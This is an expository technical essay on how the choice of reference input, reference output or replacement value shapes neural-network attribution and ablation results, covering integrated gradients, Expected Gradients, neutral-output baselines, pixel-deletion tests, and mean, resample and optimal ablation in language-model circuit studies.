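When the reference is a constant input, integrated gradients gives zero credit to any feature that equals its reference value, because it multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale can't count toward the label "killer whale". Sturmfels and colleagues also give a medical example. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but if the reference is also zero, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's warning.

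Their article is the starting point for systematic comparisons of reference inputs. They explained a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet from several starting images, and each alternative to a constant had its own drawback:

- The valid image farthest from the actual one has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the actual image.
- A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
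- Random noise can match an actual pixel by chance, which leaves scattered blind spots unless one averages over many draws.
- Random training images, as in Expected Gradients, need more samples before the attributions add up to the right total.

The "uniform baseline" here is noise with values drawn from a uniform distribution, not a constant image or an input with a uniform output.

Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best reference. Training images and uniform noise did well as references in tests that deleted the highest-ranked pixels, but the researchers have doubts about that kind of test. They did not try the mean image. All three researchers also helped develop Expected Gradients, though their article is fairly even-handed about it.

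They also showed why a convincing heat map is weak evidence of what a network relies on. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, and trained a network that classified more than 99% of the test images correctly. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, highlighted the strokes that people would expect to matter, while Expected Gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

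If we average the completeness equation over the random inputs x′, we find that the attributions of Expected Gradients add up to f(x) minus the average of f(x′), which is the network's mean output. So Expected Gradients uses the mean reference for its total, even though it draws random inputs. Attributions from the mean input add up to f(x) minus the output at the mean input, and that output usually differs from the mean output.

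The two methods can disagree only when the network's response is nonlinear. For a linear network, both give feature i a credit of wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its mean.

### A worked example with a curved function

Suppose x₁ and x₂ in Hentschel's function are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The output at the mean input, (0, 0), is (0 − 1)² + 0 = 1. The mean output is 2, because x₁ − 1 has mean −1 and variance 1, so its square averages (−1)² + 1 = 2, while x₂ averages 0. Averaging the inputs first removes the variance of x₁, which adds 1 to the mean output.

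Hentschel argues that an attribution should explain why a network predicts f(x) instead of a neutral prediction. He defines the neutral prediction as the best constant prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case. For squared error, this is the mean outcome, which is 2 here.

The inputs with an output of exactly 2 form the curve x₂ = 2 − (x₁ − 1)², and the mean input isn't on it. Hentschel's method averages integrated gradients over the inputs on this curve, giving more weight to those that are more common in the data. In real data hardly any input is exactly neutral, so he gives the most weight to inputs with nearly neutral predictions. He then adjusts the weights until the average prediction is exactly neutral.

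On the curve, (x₁ − 1)² averages about 1.56 and x₂ about 0.44. The average of x₂ is above zero because an input with x₁ near its usual value of 0 needs an x₂ near 1 to reach an output of 2. The next table uses the input (3, 1) again and includes the neutral input closest to the mean, which Hentschel suggests for cases such as audits, where someone has to show a single reference.

| Reference | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Total | Difference from Hentschel's target |
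|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (0, 0) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | (+0.56, +0.44) |
| Random inputs (Expected Gradients) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | (−0.44, +0.44) |
| Closest neutral input (−0.37, 0.13) | 2.13 | 0.87 | 3.00 | (−0.31, +0.31) |
| All neutral inputs (Hentschel's target) | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3.00 | none |

Compared with this target, the attributions from the mean input have the wrong total, because they account for a change of 4 instead of 3. Expected Gradients gives the right total but divides it differently among the features. More data would not remove either difference. Both differences are the same for every input in this example, because changing the reference only changes the constant subtracted from each feature's credit. In most networks, the differences would vary from input to input.

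Random references also add sampling error. Hentschel measures it by adding the variances of the two features' credits across reference inputs. The sum is 7 for Expected Gradients (6 from x₁ and 1 from x₂) and 1.83 for neutral inputs, so Expected Gradients needs about 3.8 times as many references for the same precision. Neutral references vary less partly because they all have the same output. This keeps the total credit constant, so any increase in one feature's credit is matched by an equal decrease in the other's.

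The mean input has no sampling error. Its squared distance from Hentschel's target is about 0.51, while Expected Gradients with m draws has an average squared distance of about 0.39 + 7/m. With fewer than about 60 draws, the mean input is closer to the target on average, even though its attributions have the wrong total.

These differences are errors only if one accepts Hentschel's target. For someone who wants to know how an input differs from a randomly drawn one, Expected Gradients is right and Hentschel's attributions are off by (+0.44, −0.44). Under his target, x₂ also oddly gets a credit of −0.44 when x₂ = 0, the most ordinary value for that feature, whereas Expected Gradients gives it zero. Hentschel regards such credits as real structure because neutral predictions tend to come with a raised x₂. But his evidence comes from a single-author working paper that uses his own method as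 the standard for its comparisons.

Every neutral input has the same output, so Hentschel's target corresponds to the mean reference output, and his argument for a neutral prediction supports that choice. His objection to Expected Gradients is about how the method divides credit among input features, so it doesn't count against random-sample reference outputs in L3D.

L3D with a mean reference would get a gradient of zero for an input such as (1, 2), whose output equals the mean. Hentschel's method gives this input credits of −1.56 for x₁ and +1.56 for x₂, two large effects that cancel.

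### Digits and house prices

Hentschel also compared references on two trained networks. One classifies 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits and got 98.1% of the test images right. The other predicts the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, from about 290 features and explained 78.5% of the variance in prices it hadn't seen.

Averaging each pixel's absolute attribution over 540 test images shows which pixels matter overall. The results for the mean image and for random images correlated at 0.995, while those for the black image correlated with the others at only 0.75 to 0.77. This fits the blind spot described earlier, since a black reference assigns no attribution to black pixels, and a missing stroke can distinguish one digit from another.

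Explanations of single cases agreed less well. The table compares each reference with Hentschel's neutral inputs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two attributions point in the same direction, where 1 means the directions are identical.

| Comparison with Hentschel's method | Digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of overall importance, mean input | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Correlation of overall importance, random inputs | 0.989 | 0.996 |
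| Median cosine similarity, mean input | 0.94 | 0.988 |
| Median cosine similarity, random inputs | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| Same top pixel or feature, mean input | 59% | about 80% |
| Same top pixel or feature, random inputs | 55% | about 80% |

For digits, the most important pixel changes in over 40% of images when switching from either reference to Hentschel's. This figure overstates the difference, because two pixels with nearly equal credit can swap ranks after a tiny change. But the five most important pixels also overlap by only about 75% on average, and a cosine similarity of 0.95 still means an angle of 18° between the two attributions.

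Hentschel does not report how often the mean input and random inputs agree on individual cases. Based on his percentages, the two could share the top pixel in anywhere from 14% to 96% of digit images. For house prices, they could give different top features in up to about 40% of cases.

Averaging over many cases hides these differences, because a change of reference can raise a feature's credit in one case and lower it in another. In the worked example, the average absolute credit for x₁ is 1.64 with the mean input, 1.78 with random inputs and 1.68 with neutral inputs, even though the credit for a single input can change by a full unit. The digits probably raise the overall correlation further, because every method ranks the nearly always blank pixels at the edge as less important than those in the middle.

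The house-price network shows how much reference outputs can differ on real data. Converted from logarithms to dollars, the neutral prediction is about $165,000, the prediction for the mean input is about $155,000, and the average over 1,000 random inputs is about $163,000. An explanation that starts from the mean input has to account for an extra 6% or so of every price. Hentschel describes this network as close to linear, which explains why the references mostly agree.

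The digits are a weaker test of Hentschel's own method because a classifier this accurate rarely predicts all ten digits with similar probability, so few real images can be neutral by themselves. The weights in his reference set are spread as widely as if 341 of the 1,257 training images counted equally. The set is probably neutral mainly because confident predictions for different digits cancel. That makes his method resemble Expected Gradients, and the variance ratio between the two methods fell from 3.83 in the worked example to a median of 1.08 on the digits.

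Hentschel defines the neutral output as the arithmetic mean of the predicted probabilities. Even Expected Gradients isn't exactly neutral by this definition, because he computes attributions for the logits here. The reference output of Expected Gradients is then the average of the logits, which softmax turns into the normalised geometric mean of the predictions.

Computation time may matter more than accuracy when the references give such similar attributions. Explaining 1,000 house prices took 18.7 seconds with 1,000 random inputs and 1.5 seconds with a reduced set of 123 nearly neutral ones. The mean input was the fastest because it needs only one reference.

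### What counts as a neutral output

Hentschel's method depends on his definition of neutral, and others define it differently. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes inputs that are uninformative for a person, for the data or for the network. A black image is uninformative for a person but highly informative for a network that separates black images from white ones. The average training image is neutral relative to the data. Tan wants an input that is neutral for the network.

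The proposed reference is the input whose predicted probabilities have the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how evenly the probability is spread. For n classes it equals log n − D(p‖u), where u is the uniform reference. Maximising entropy brings the prediction as close as possible to uniform, so this method sets a uniform reference output through the input. Tan finds this input by gradient ascent, changing it step by step in the direction that raises entropy fastest.

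Tan first tested the idea on small made-up tables in which only some features determine the label, so the correct attributions are clear. The constant input that gave the most accurate attributions was close to the one with the highest entropy. For handwritten digits the correct attributions aren't known, so Tan combined 17 explanation methods into a consensus and looked for the constant input that best reproduced it. On two networks this input was very close to the entropy maximum. On two others, where the maximum was further from zero, it was less close.

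Tan also compared references by deleting pixels and measuring the change in entropy. The table shows the average scores for two networks trained on digits. Higher scores are better.

| Reference input | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 |
| Average of training data | 0.274 | 0.503 |
| Maximum entropy, same value for every pixel | 0.277 | 0.542 |
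| Maximum entropy, any image | 0.321 | 0.511 |

The maximum-entropy image clearly performed best on one network but did worse than zeros on the other. Restricting it to a single value made it slightly better than zeros on both. The test is biased toward the method, because it fills the deleted pixels from the maximum-entropy input and scores the outcome by entropy.

The gradient ascent search may also find a different input from each starting point, because many inputs can have a nearly uniform output. Nothing keeps the result close to a real image, so it could distort the attributions in the same way as the altered microscope picture.

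For classifiers, Hentschel chooses the class frequencies as the reference output, since they are the best prediction without any information about the case. They differ from Tan's uniform output when some classes are more common than others.

Suppose that 1% of card payments are fraudulent and a network gives one payment a 1% chance of fraud. If the reference output is set to the class frequencies, the feature attributions for that payment sum to 0 on the log-odds scale. With a uniform reference, they sum to −4.6. For a payment that the network gives a 50% chance of fraud, the attributions sum to 0 with the uniform reference and +4.6 with the class frequencies.

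The low base rate of fraud isn't a property of any single payment, but a method that satisfies completeness and uses a uniform reference output must divide it among that payment's features. This is a reason to use the class frequencies as the reference when attributing to input features. The argument is weaker for weights, because a network can store the base rate in the biases of its final layer, and a method such as L3D can credit those biases directly.

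Izzo and colleagues use the value at which a binary decision flips as the reference output. This is the same as the uniform reference when the threshold is 0.5. For a bank that blocks every payment with a fraud probability above 5%, the reference would be 0.05, and the attributions would explain how far a payment is from being blocked. This is a third sensible definition of neutral, and it depends on how people use the network.

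Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, applies the same argument to Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect on the prediction over all orders of revealing the features, and computing it requires reference values for the features still hidden. Researchers often take these from the full training data, a random subset or a few cluster centres. Hentschel would again draw them from cases with nearly neutral predictions.

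A 2025 approach based on unlearning uses a less confident version of the network's own prediction for each image as the reference output, instead of one neutral output for all inputs. It adjusts a copy of the network to be less confident about the image, then alters the image until the original network's prediction matches that reduced confidence. This avoids the fixed blind spot of a baseline such as black, but the attribution totals for two images are measured from different reference outputs, which makes them harder to compare.

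### How the reference changes the question

No experiment can settle which definition of neutral is right, because each suits a different question. The Lorenz-63 study, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, reviews an example from climate research. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures, then explained its output for 2022 relative to each of three reference inputs.

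| Reference input | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? | Credit spread over the tropics and subtropics |
| Average map for 1850–1880 | Why is 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Credit mainly for land and mid-latitude oceans |
| Map for 2025 | Why is 2022 about 0.3°C cooler than 2025? | Small credits everywhere, with no El Niño pattern |

All three maps correctly explain the same prediction. A climate scientist who wants to understand global warming would find the 1850–1880 reference the most useful, but that preference comes from the scientist's interests, not from the network.

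Researchers can also choose a reference without noticing. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* discusses a method that multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. Near zero, f(x) − f(0) is approximately the sum of these products, so the method implicitly uses an all-zero input as its reference. In the original coordinates of the Lorenz system, the all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium outside the two lobes. But researchers usually standardise inputs before training by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents the mean state, so standardising changes the implicit reference from a constant to the mean input.

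The study also tested the explanations against the known equations of the Lorenz system, from which the researchers could calculate the true slopes without using the network. They combined these slopes to make physical versions of different families of explanation methods, including methods with an implicit zero reference and methods that start from the mean state. Apart from one variant, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical version of the same family. The correlation with the other family's version was only 0.19 to 0.33.

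Two explanations can therefore disagree strongly even though each is accurate by its own definition. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the families also differ in whether they use the slope at one point or along a whole path. It also doesn't compare the mean with random inputs. But it gives a reason not to treat disagreement between methods as proof that one has failed. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They want studies to report the reference and other assumptions alongside every heat map.

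For weather forecasts, the Lorenz-63 study suggests several possible references, including the average weather for the day of the year and another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions). Another ensemble member is like a random-sample reference, except that it is drawn from plausible weather for that day instead of the whole historical record. This reference would suit a forecaster who wants to know why one forecast has a storm and another doesn't.

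Opposite-class references narrow the sample in a similar way. To explain why a bank rejected a loan application, Hentschel suggests drawing the reference inputs from accepted applications. The attributions then add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score of accepted applicants, and they leave out whatever rejected and accepted applicants have in common. He treats this as a legitimate question that also requires specifying which group to compare with.

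In medicine, zero or average values may describe no possible patient. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger et al., 2025) instead uses counterfactual references, which are altered versions of a patient's data that would lead to a different prediction. On three medical data sets, it reports more faithful and medically relevant attributions than with standard references. This supports the approach for diagnosis, where doctors usually want to know what separates a patient from a healthy person. The results are less relevant to networks with hundreds of classes, because someone would first have to choose the other class.

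Researchers could apply the same restriction to reference outputs by having L3D pair each input only with inputs from other classes. This would avoid the small gradients that arise when two confident predictions agree. In a balanced ten-class problem, it would replace about one pair in ten. However, the method would no longer measure differences within a class, so it might miss subnetworks that matter only for those differences.

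## Experiments that replace parts of an input or a network

Researchers can test whether a group of pixels or an activation matters by overwriting it and running the network again. Most of these experiments use the network's unaltered output, f(x), as the reference output and measure the change from it, as do the SPD and VPD methods for decomposing weights. Researchers still have to choose a replacement value, and the usual candidates are again a constant such as zero, the average over the data, or the value from another input.

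### From the reference output to the replacement value

Some of the earlier algebra applies directly to overwriting an activation. Suppose an activation is 0 for half of the inputs and 4 for the rest, and the later layers pass it to the output unchanged. Overwriting it with its mean, 2, always causes a squared error of 4. Overwriting it with its value on a random input causes a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8. Overwriting it with a constant of 10 causes an average squared error of 68, which is the activation's variance, 4, plus the squared distance between the constant and the mean, 64.

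The doubling and the added term match the results for reference outputs. They hold whenever the output depends linearly on the activation, with the same slopes for every input. Switching from the mean to random values then doubles every component's score, so the ranking stays the same.

In most networks, a replacement value passes through later layers that are not linear. Suppose the next unit computes max(0, a − 3), so the original outputs are 0 and 1. Replacing a with its mean gives an output of 0 for every input and an average squared error of ½. Replacing a with random values also gives an average squared error of ½, so random replacement no longer produces twice the error of mean replacement.

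A reference output never enters the network, so evidence that an odd replacement value disrupts a network does not count against using the same kind of value as a reference output. But in both settings, the choice of value affects what the experiment measures. A constant such as zero removes everything the activation contributes, including the part that is the same for every input. A mean or random-sample value keeps that shared part, unless nonlinear steps distort it, and removes what varies.

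### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test scores an attribution method by overwriting an image's pixels a few at a time, starting with those the method ranks highest, and adding up the class's logits after each step. A good ranking should make the logit fall quickly, so a lower total is better. The insertion test starts from a fully overwritten image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher total is better.

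*Back to the Baseline* applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value, and the same happened with a vision transformer. The eleven replacements included single colours such as black, the average colour of the data set or picture, random noise and shuffled pixels. None of them copied pixels from another random picture, so the study does not test random-sample references.

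The researchers also show that the problem occurs in a linear network, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. Overwriting feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value. The best order therefore starts with the largest product, and integrated gradients from a zero input give this order. If we add random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, so the best order depends only on the weights.

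They conclude that saliency, which ranks features by their weights from largest to smallest, is optimal for this noise. The sign appears to be wrong, because the noise averages +½ and so raises the output most for features with large positive weights. Starting with the smallest weight therefore gives the lowest deletion score. The table uses the weights (3, 2, 1) and the values (1, 3, 1), which give an output of 10.

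| Order of deletion | Score with zero | Average score with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product first | 5 | 36.5 |
| Largest weight first | 8 | 37 |
| Smallest weight first | 12 | 35 |

Saliency would be optimal for noise between −1 and 0, and every order would tie on average if the noise had a mean of zero. The paper's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because the best order depends on the replacement even in a network this simple.

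Insertion gave much more stable rankings on the ResNet50, but this may be misleading. The researchers measured how unusual each partly overwritten image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution by this measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion may therefore reward any method that quickly makes an unusual image more like the training images in these features. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, an existing remedy, also gave rankings that changed with the replacement.

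A good replacement should remove information without making the image unusual, and none of the existing replacements did both. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the image furthest from the training data. Many completely overwritten images still produced confident predictions. This was true of most replacements according to the main text, but of "some" according to the appendix, which shows eight of them. In either case, an image that looks empty may not produce a uniform output.

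Filling the deleted region with a generative model can put back the information that deletion was meant to remove. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, deletion removes the snow first, and the generative model then paints in more snow, so the image looks normal but still contains the feature the network relies on.

Another method makes a replacement image for each network. It starts with the average amplitude of each spatial frequency in the data set, then adjusts the phases until the features entering the last layer are as close to zero as possible. If these features reach zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases. When the biases are nearly equal, the predicted probabilities are nearly uniform, so the method resembles Tan's maximum-entropy input.

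The new image offers a better trade-off than the other replacements in a plot, but no figures are reported. The test also favours this image, because features of zero almost guarantee low logits and keep the distance to the nearest training image no greater than the length of the shortest feature vector in the training data. The network may not treat such an image as normal, since unfamiliar pictures tended to have smaller features in the GradNorm experiments. The correct attributions for a ResNet50 are also unknown, so a better trade-off doesn't prove that the deletion test now ranks the methods correctly.

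### Four ways to overwrite an activation

In language model research, ablation means overwriting an activation with another value. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over the data, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. Optimal ablation searches for the constant that changes the network's output least on average.

A small example shows how the ablations differ. Two activations, a and b, are both 1 for half of the inputs and both −1 for the rest. A later unit multiplies them, so its output is always 1. The table gives the average squared error of this output after each ablation.

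| What we overwrite | New values of (a, b) | Product | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with zero or the mean | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Both, from one other input | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Both, from two separate inputs | Any combination of 1 and −1 | 1 or −1 | 2 |
| Both, with optimal constants | (1, 1), for example | 1 | 0 |
| Only a, with zero or the mean | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Only a, from another input | Any combination of 1 and −1 | 1 or −1 | 2 |

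Replacing both activations with their means creates a combination that never occurs, and this changes the output even though the output is the same for every input. Copying both activations from the same input avoids this because it preserves their correlation. Copying them from separate inputs breaks the correlation and does twice as much damage as using the means. Resampling only a has the same effect, because b still comes from the original input.

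Resample ablation therefore preserves correlations only among activations that we copy together. A random-sample reference output preserves the correlations among all its entries, because we take the whole vector from one input. A mean reference of (0, 0) would also be harmless here, since nothing multiplies its entries.

### The case against mean ablation

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argued in detail for resampling. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a network does something. If the hypothesis treats certain activations as interchangeable or irrelevant, the method replaces them with values from other inputs and checks whether performance stays the same.

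When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information about the current input that matters for the task. They rarely mean that the network would work with any value there, since a huge number would wreck almost any computation. Resampling directly tests whether the component carries such information, because it keeps the component's values in their usual range but removes their connection to the input.

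Redwood Research has three objections to zero and mean ablation, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates them with invented examples, not measurements.

The first is that both can give a component a value it never has on real inputs, as in the example with two activations.

The second is that such a value can have unpredictable effects on performance. Suppose that setting an irrelevant component to its mean raises a regression network's answers by 1, and the correct answer is 10. If the network originally answered 12, the error grows from 2 to 3 and the component seems useful. If it originally answered 8, the error shrinks from 2 to 1 and the component seems harmful. Measured from the network's original output, the change would be 1 in both cases, which removes the contradiction but still gives an irrelevant component some importance.

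The third objection is that a fixed value removes variation that the network may rely on. In the appendix's example, a network trained with components randomly switched off normally uses components M1 and M2, but uses M3 when M2 is off. Zero ablation of M2 activates this backup, so performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. If we resample M2 instead, the network still uses M2's output, which is now wrong, and performs much worse. Both results are correct, and which is more useful depends on whether we want to know if the network can manage without M2 or if it normally uses M2.

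Researchers using causal scrubbing also have to choose which activations to copy together. By default, all the irrelevant activations that feed into a given component come from one random input, and different components use separate random inputs. The appendix argues against resampling every activation separately because the network should receive "somewhat reasonable" combinations. Researchers can also divide the same network into components in many ways, and each division would give a different test. According to the appendix, other ways of grouping the activations are acceptable too, but they test slightly different hypotheses.

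The method's final score, the percentage of loss recovered, depends on a separate choice of reference output. The score is 100% if the altered network performs as well as the original, and 0% if its loss equals the loss after shuffling the original network's outputs among the inputs, which pairs each correct label with the output for a random input.

Suppose two classes are equally common and a network always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.11, which rises to 1.20 after shuffling. An altered network that ignores its input and always predicts (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.69. On a scale where the shuffled loss is 0% and the original loss is 100%, it recovers 46% of the loss. It would score 0% if the scale started at the loss of the mean prediction, which is also (0.5, 0.5).

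According to the appendix, the shuffled loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated guess made without information, but shuffling is preferable because the aim is to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, including the wrong ones. The appendix also describes the percentage as not very meaningful as a fraction. The score can still help to compare hypotheses on the same task, since changing the zero point does not change their order.

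### How much damage comes from the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, disagree with the preference for resampling. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the network needed, from spoofing, the harm from misleading information in the replacement value. A value from another input may lead the network to treat the current input as that other one, even if the value is normal.

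They also question the goal of keeping activations in-distribution. We can usually predict an activation almost exactly from others in the same layer, so changing any one of them, even to a resampled value, produces a combination that would practically never occur in the network. It is more useful to ask whether the later layers respond to the change as they would to a meaningful one.

Optimal ablation is meant to reduce spoofing. It uses the constant that minimises the average divergence between the altered and original outputs. Li and Janson find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average divergence. For resample ablation, the divergence is averaged over many constants, one for each input we might draw, so it can't be lower than the average divergence for the best of those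 constants. The optimal constant does at least as well as that one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". They ablated individual components and measured how much the predictions changed. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which copies activations from the same sentence with different random names.

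| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

Mean and resample ablation agree almost equally well with the counterfactual ranking, even though resampling does more damage. Judging by the two medians, it does roughly 1.9 times as much, which is close to the factor of two for a linear network. This estimate is rough because each median may come from a different component. Linearity also can't explain the whole result. In a linear network the optimal constant would equal the mean, but in the experiment it does about a third as much damage as the mean.

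The gaps are larger when many components change at once. A circuit is a small set of connections that should be enough for the task, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each kind of ablation. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The resampling loss was therefore about three times the mean-ablation loss.

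Comparisons with circuits that researchers found by hand support the view that spoofing inflates these losses. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-found IOI circuit. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-found one. The smaller gap is more plausible if the hand-found circuit contains most of the important parts, but this is an assumption, and researchers used ablation to find that circuit.

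A weakness of optimal ablation, which Li and Janson acknowledge, is that a constant that minimises the damage may activate a mechanism the network didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The M3 backup in the causal scrubbing example illustrates this risk, although that network was trained to cope with missing components.

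The large losses from resampling don't count against a random-sample reference output, which can't mislead later layers.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same IOI circuit in several ways. The original study of the circuit mean-ablated the outputs of components outside it and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the prompt. Miller and his co-authors changed how the test was done, including by ablating individual connections instead of whole components, and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

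Resampling gave systematically lower scores than the mean. The difference was statistically significant for ablations of whole components but not for ablations of connections. The circuit also scored higher when the mean was taken over more prompts.

Another of their tests shows that resampling can insert information as well as remove it. A language model had to name a famous player's sport from three possible answers. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used resample ablation instead, accuracy fell to 0%, because each replacement came from a prompt about a player of a different sport and the model confidently answered that prompt.

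The clearest evidence comes from a tiny network whose weights were set by a compiler to compute the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so a circuit can omit the connection, but it must include the connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three automatic search methods that used or approximated resampling had seemed to fail when earlier researchers compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation, but they perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resampling.

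This conclusion does apply to reference outputs. As with the regression output that was always 8, the researcher has to decide whether a constant contribution is part of the behaviour to explain. An experiment that compares a method's results with known circuits should apply the same decision to both.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both, a perfect score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave much higher scores, partly because some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.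 Errors on individual prompts can cancel out and produce a good average, so studies should also report the spread between prompts.

### Naming the rival answer

With the logit difference, the analyst chooses a specific alternative answer as the reference. The attribution then explains why the network favors one answer over the other, rather than how far its prediction lies from a typical output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this measure with others in an experiment that restores information, whereas most ablations remove it. They ran a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". They then ran the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied from the clean run. If the answer shifted from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried relevant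 information.

In this design, the reference output is the output on the corrupted prompt. Like a random-sample reference, it comes from a real input, but the researchers choose the prompt to differ from the original in one way.

One study compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping a key word for a similar one, or adding random noise to the model's representation of that word. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak importance measured for the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the study examined attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy names to the output. On clean prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping kept this pattern with the names reversed, but noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and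 0.21 on the other.

Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the name-copying heads recovered the full logit difference when words had been swapped, but only 49% of it when noise had been added. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model out-of-distribution and disrupts more than the information they meant to remove. They recommend swapping words where possible. They did not test mean ablation, so their results favor realistic replacement values over noisy ones but don't show whether random samples are better than the mean.

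They also recommend the logit difference over the probability of the correct answer, because probability can miss components that work against that answer. In one corrupted version of the IOI task, the correct name had a probability of 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect of about −0.027 to stand out, so probability missed one head known to oppose the correct answer, which scored −0.022. With a stronger corruption, the correct name had a probability of 0.0005, and probability missed both of the known opposing heads. The logit difference detected both because logits have no lower limit.

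Another advantage of the logit difference is that it gives a slope of zero to any component that raises the logits of the correct answer c and a rival s equally. This is because its gradient is J_c − J_s, the Jacobian row for c minus the row for s. The gradient of D(r‖p) is Jᵀ(p − r), which becomes the same expression if the network puts all its probability on c and the reference puts all of its on s. The logit difference is therefore closely related to choosing the rival answer as a one-hot reference, except that its weights stay at +1 and −1 however confident the network is.

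Suppose a model is given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Mary", 0.1 to "John" and 0.2 in total to words that aren't names. Head A raises the logits of all names equally. Head B raises the logit of "Mary" and lowers the logit of "John" by the same amount. The table gives the slope for each head, assuming every reference puts all its probability on one word.

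| Comparison | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text that continues with "the" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Another IOI prompt that continues with "Sarah" | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reference with all its probability on "John" | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 0 | 2 |

With a reference from random text, head A, which promotes names in general, looks more important than the head that picks the right name. This ranking is sensible if the question is why the model predicts "Mary" instead of "the". The logit difference is better for studying how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", because it is completely unaffected by head A and gives the same result every time.

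The logit difference works best when the task has two clear answers, each a single token, and the analyst wants to ignore whatever supports both. It works poorly when the competing answer is unknown or the network's whole output matters. If a component lowers the logits of both answers by the same amount, the network may stop predicting either, yet the logit difference doesn't change. It also misses the parts of the network that detect what kind of word should come next, such as a name, and anything that promotes a third answer without affecting the first two.

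A method such as L3D, which decomposes a network over ordinary text, would need someone to name a rival for every prediction. Random references avoid this. Drawing them from prompts of the same kind may be a good compromise, because it still removes most of head A's influence (second row of the table). Zhang and Nanda compared the logit difference with probability and KL divergence but not with a random-sample reference output, so only the algebra supports this compromise.
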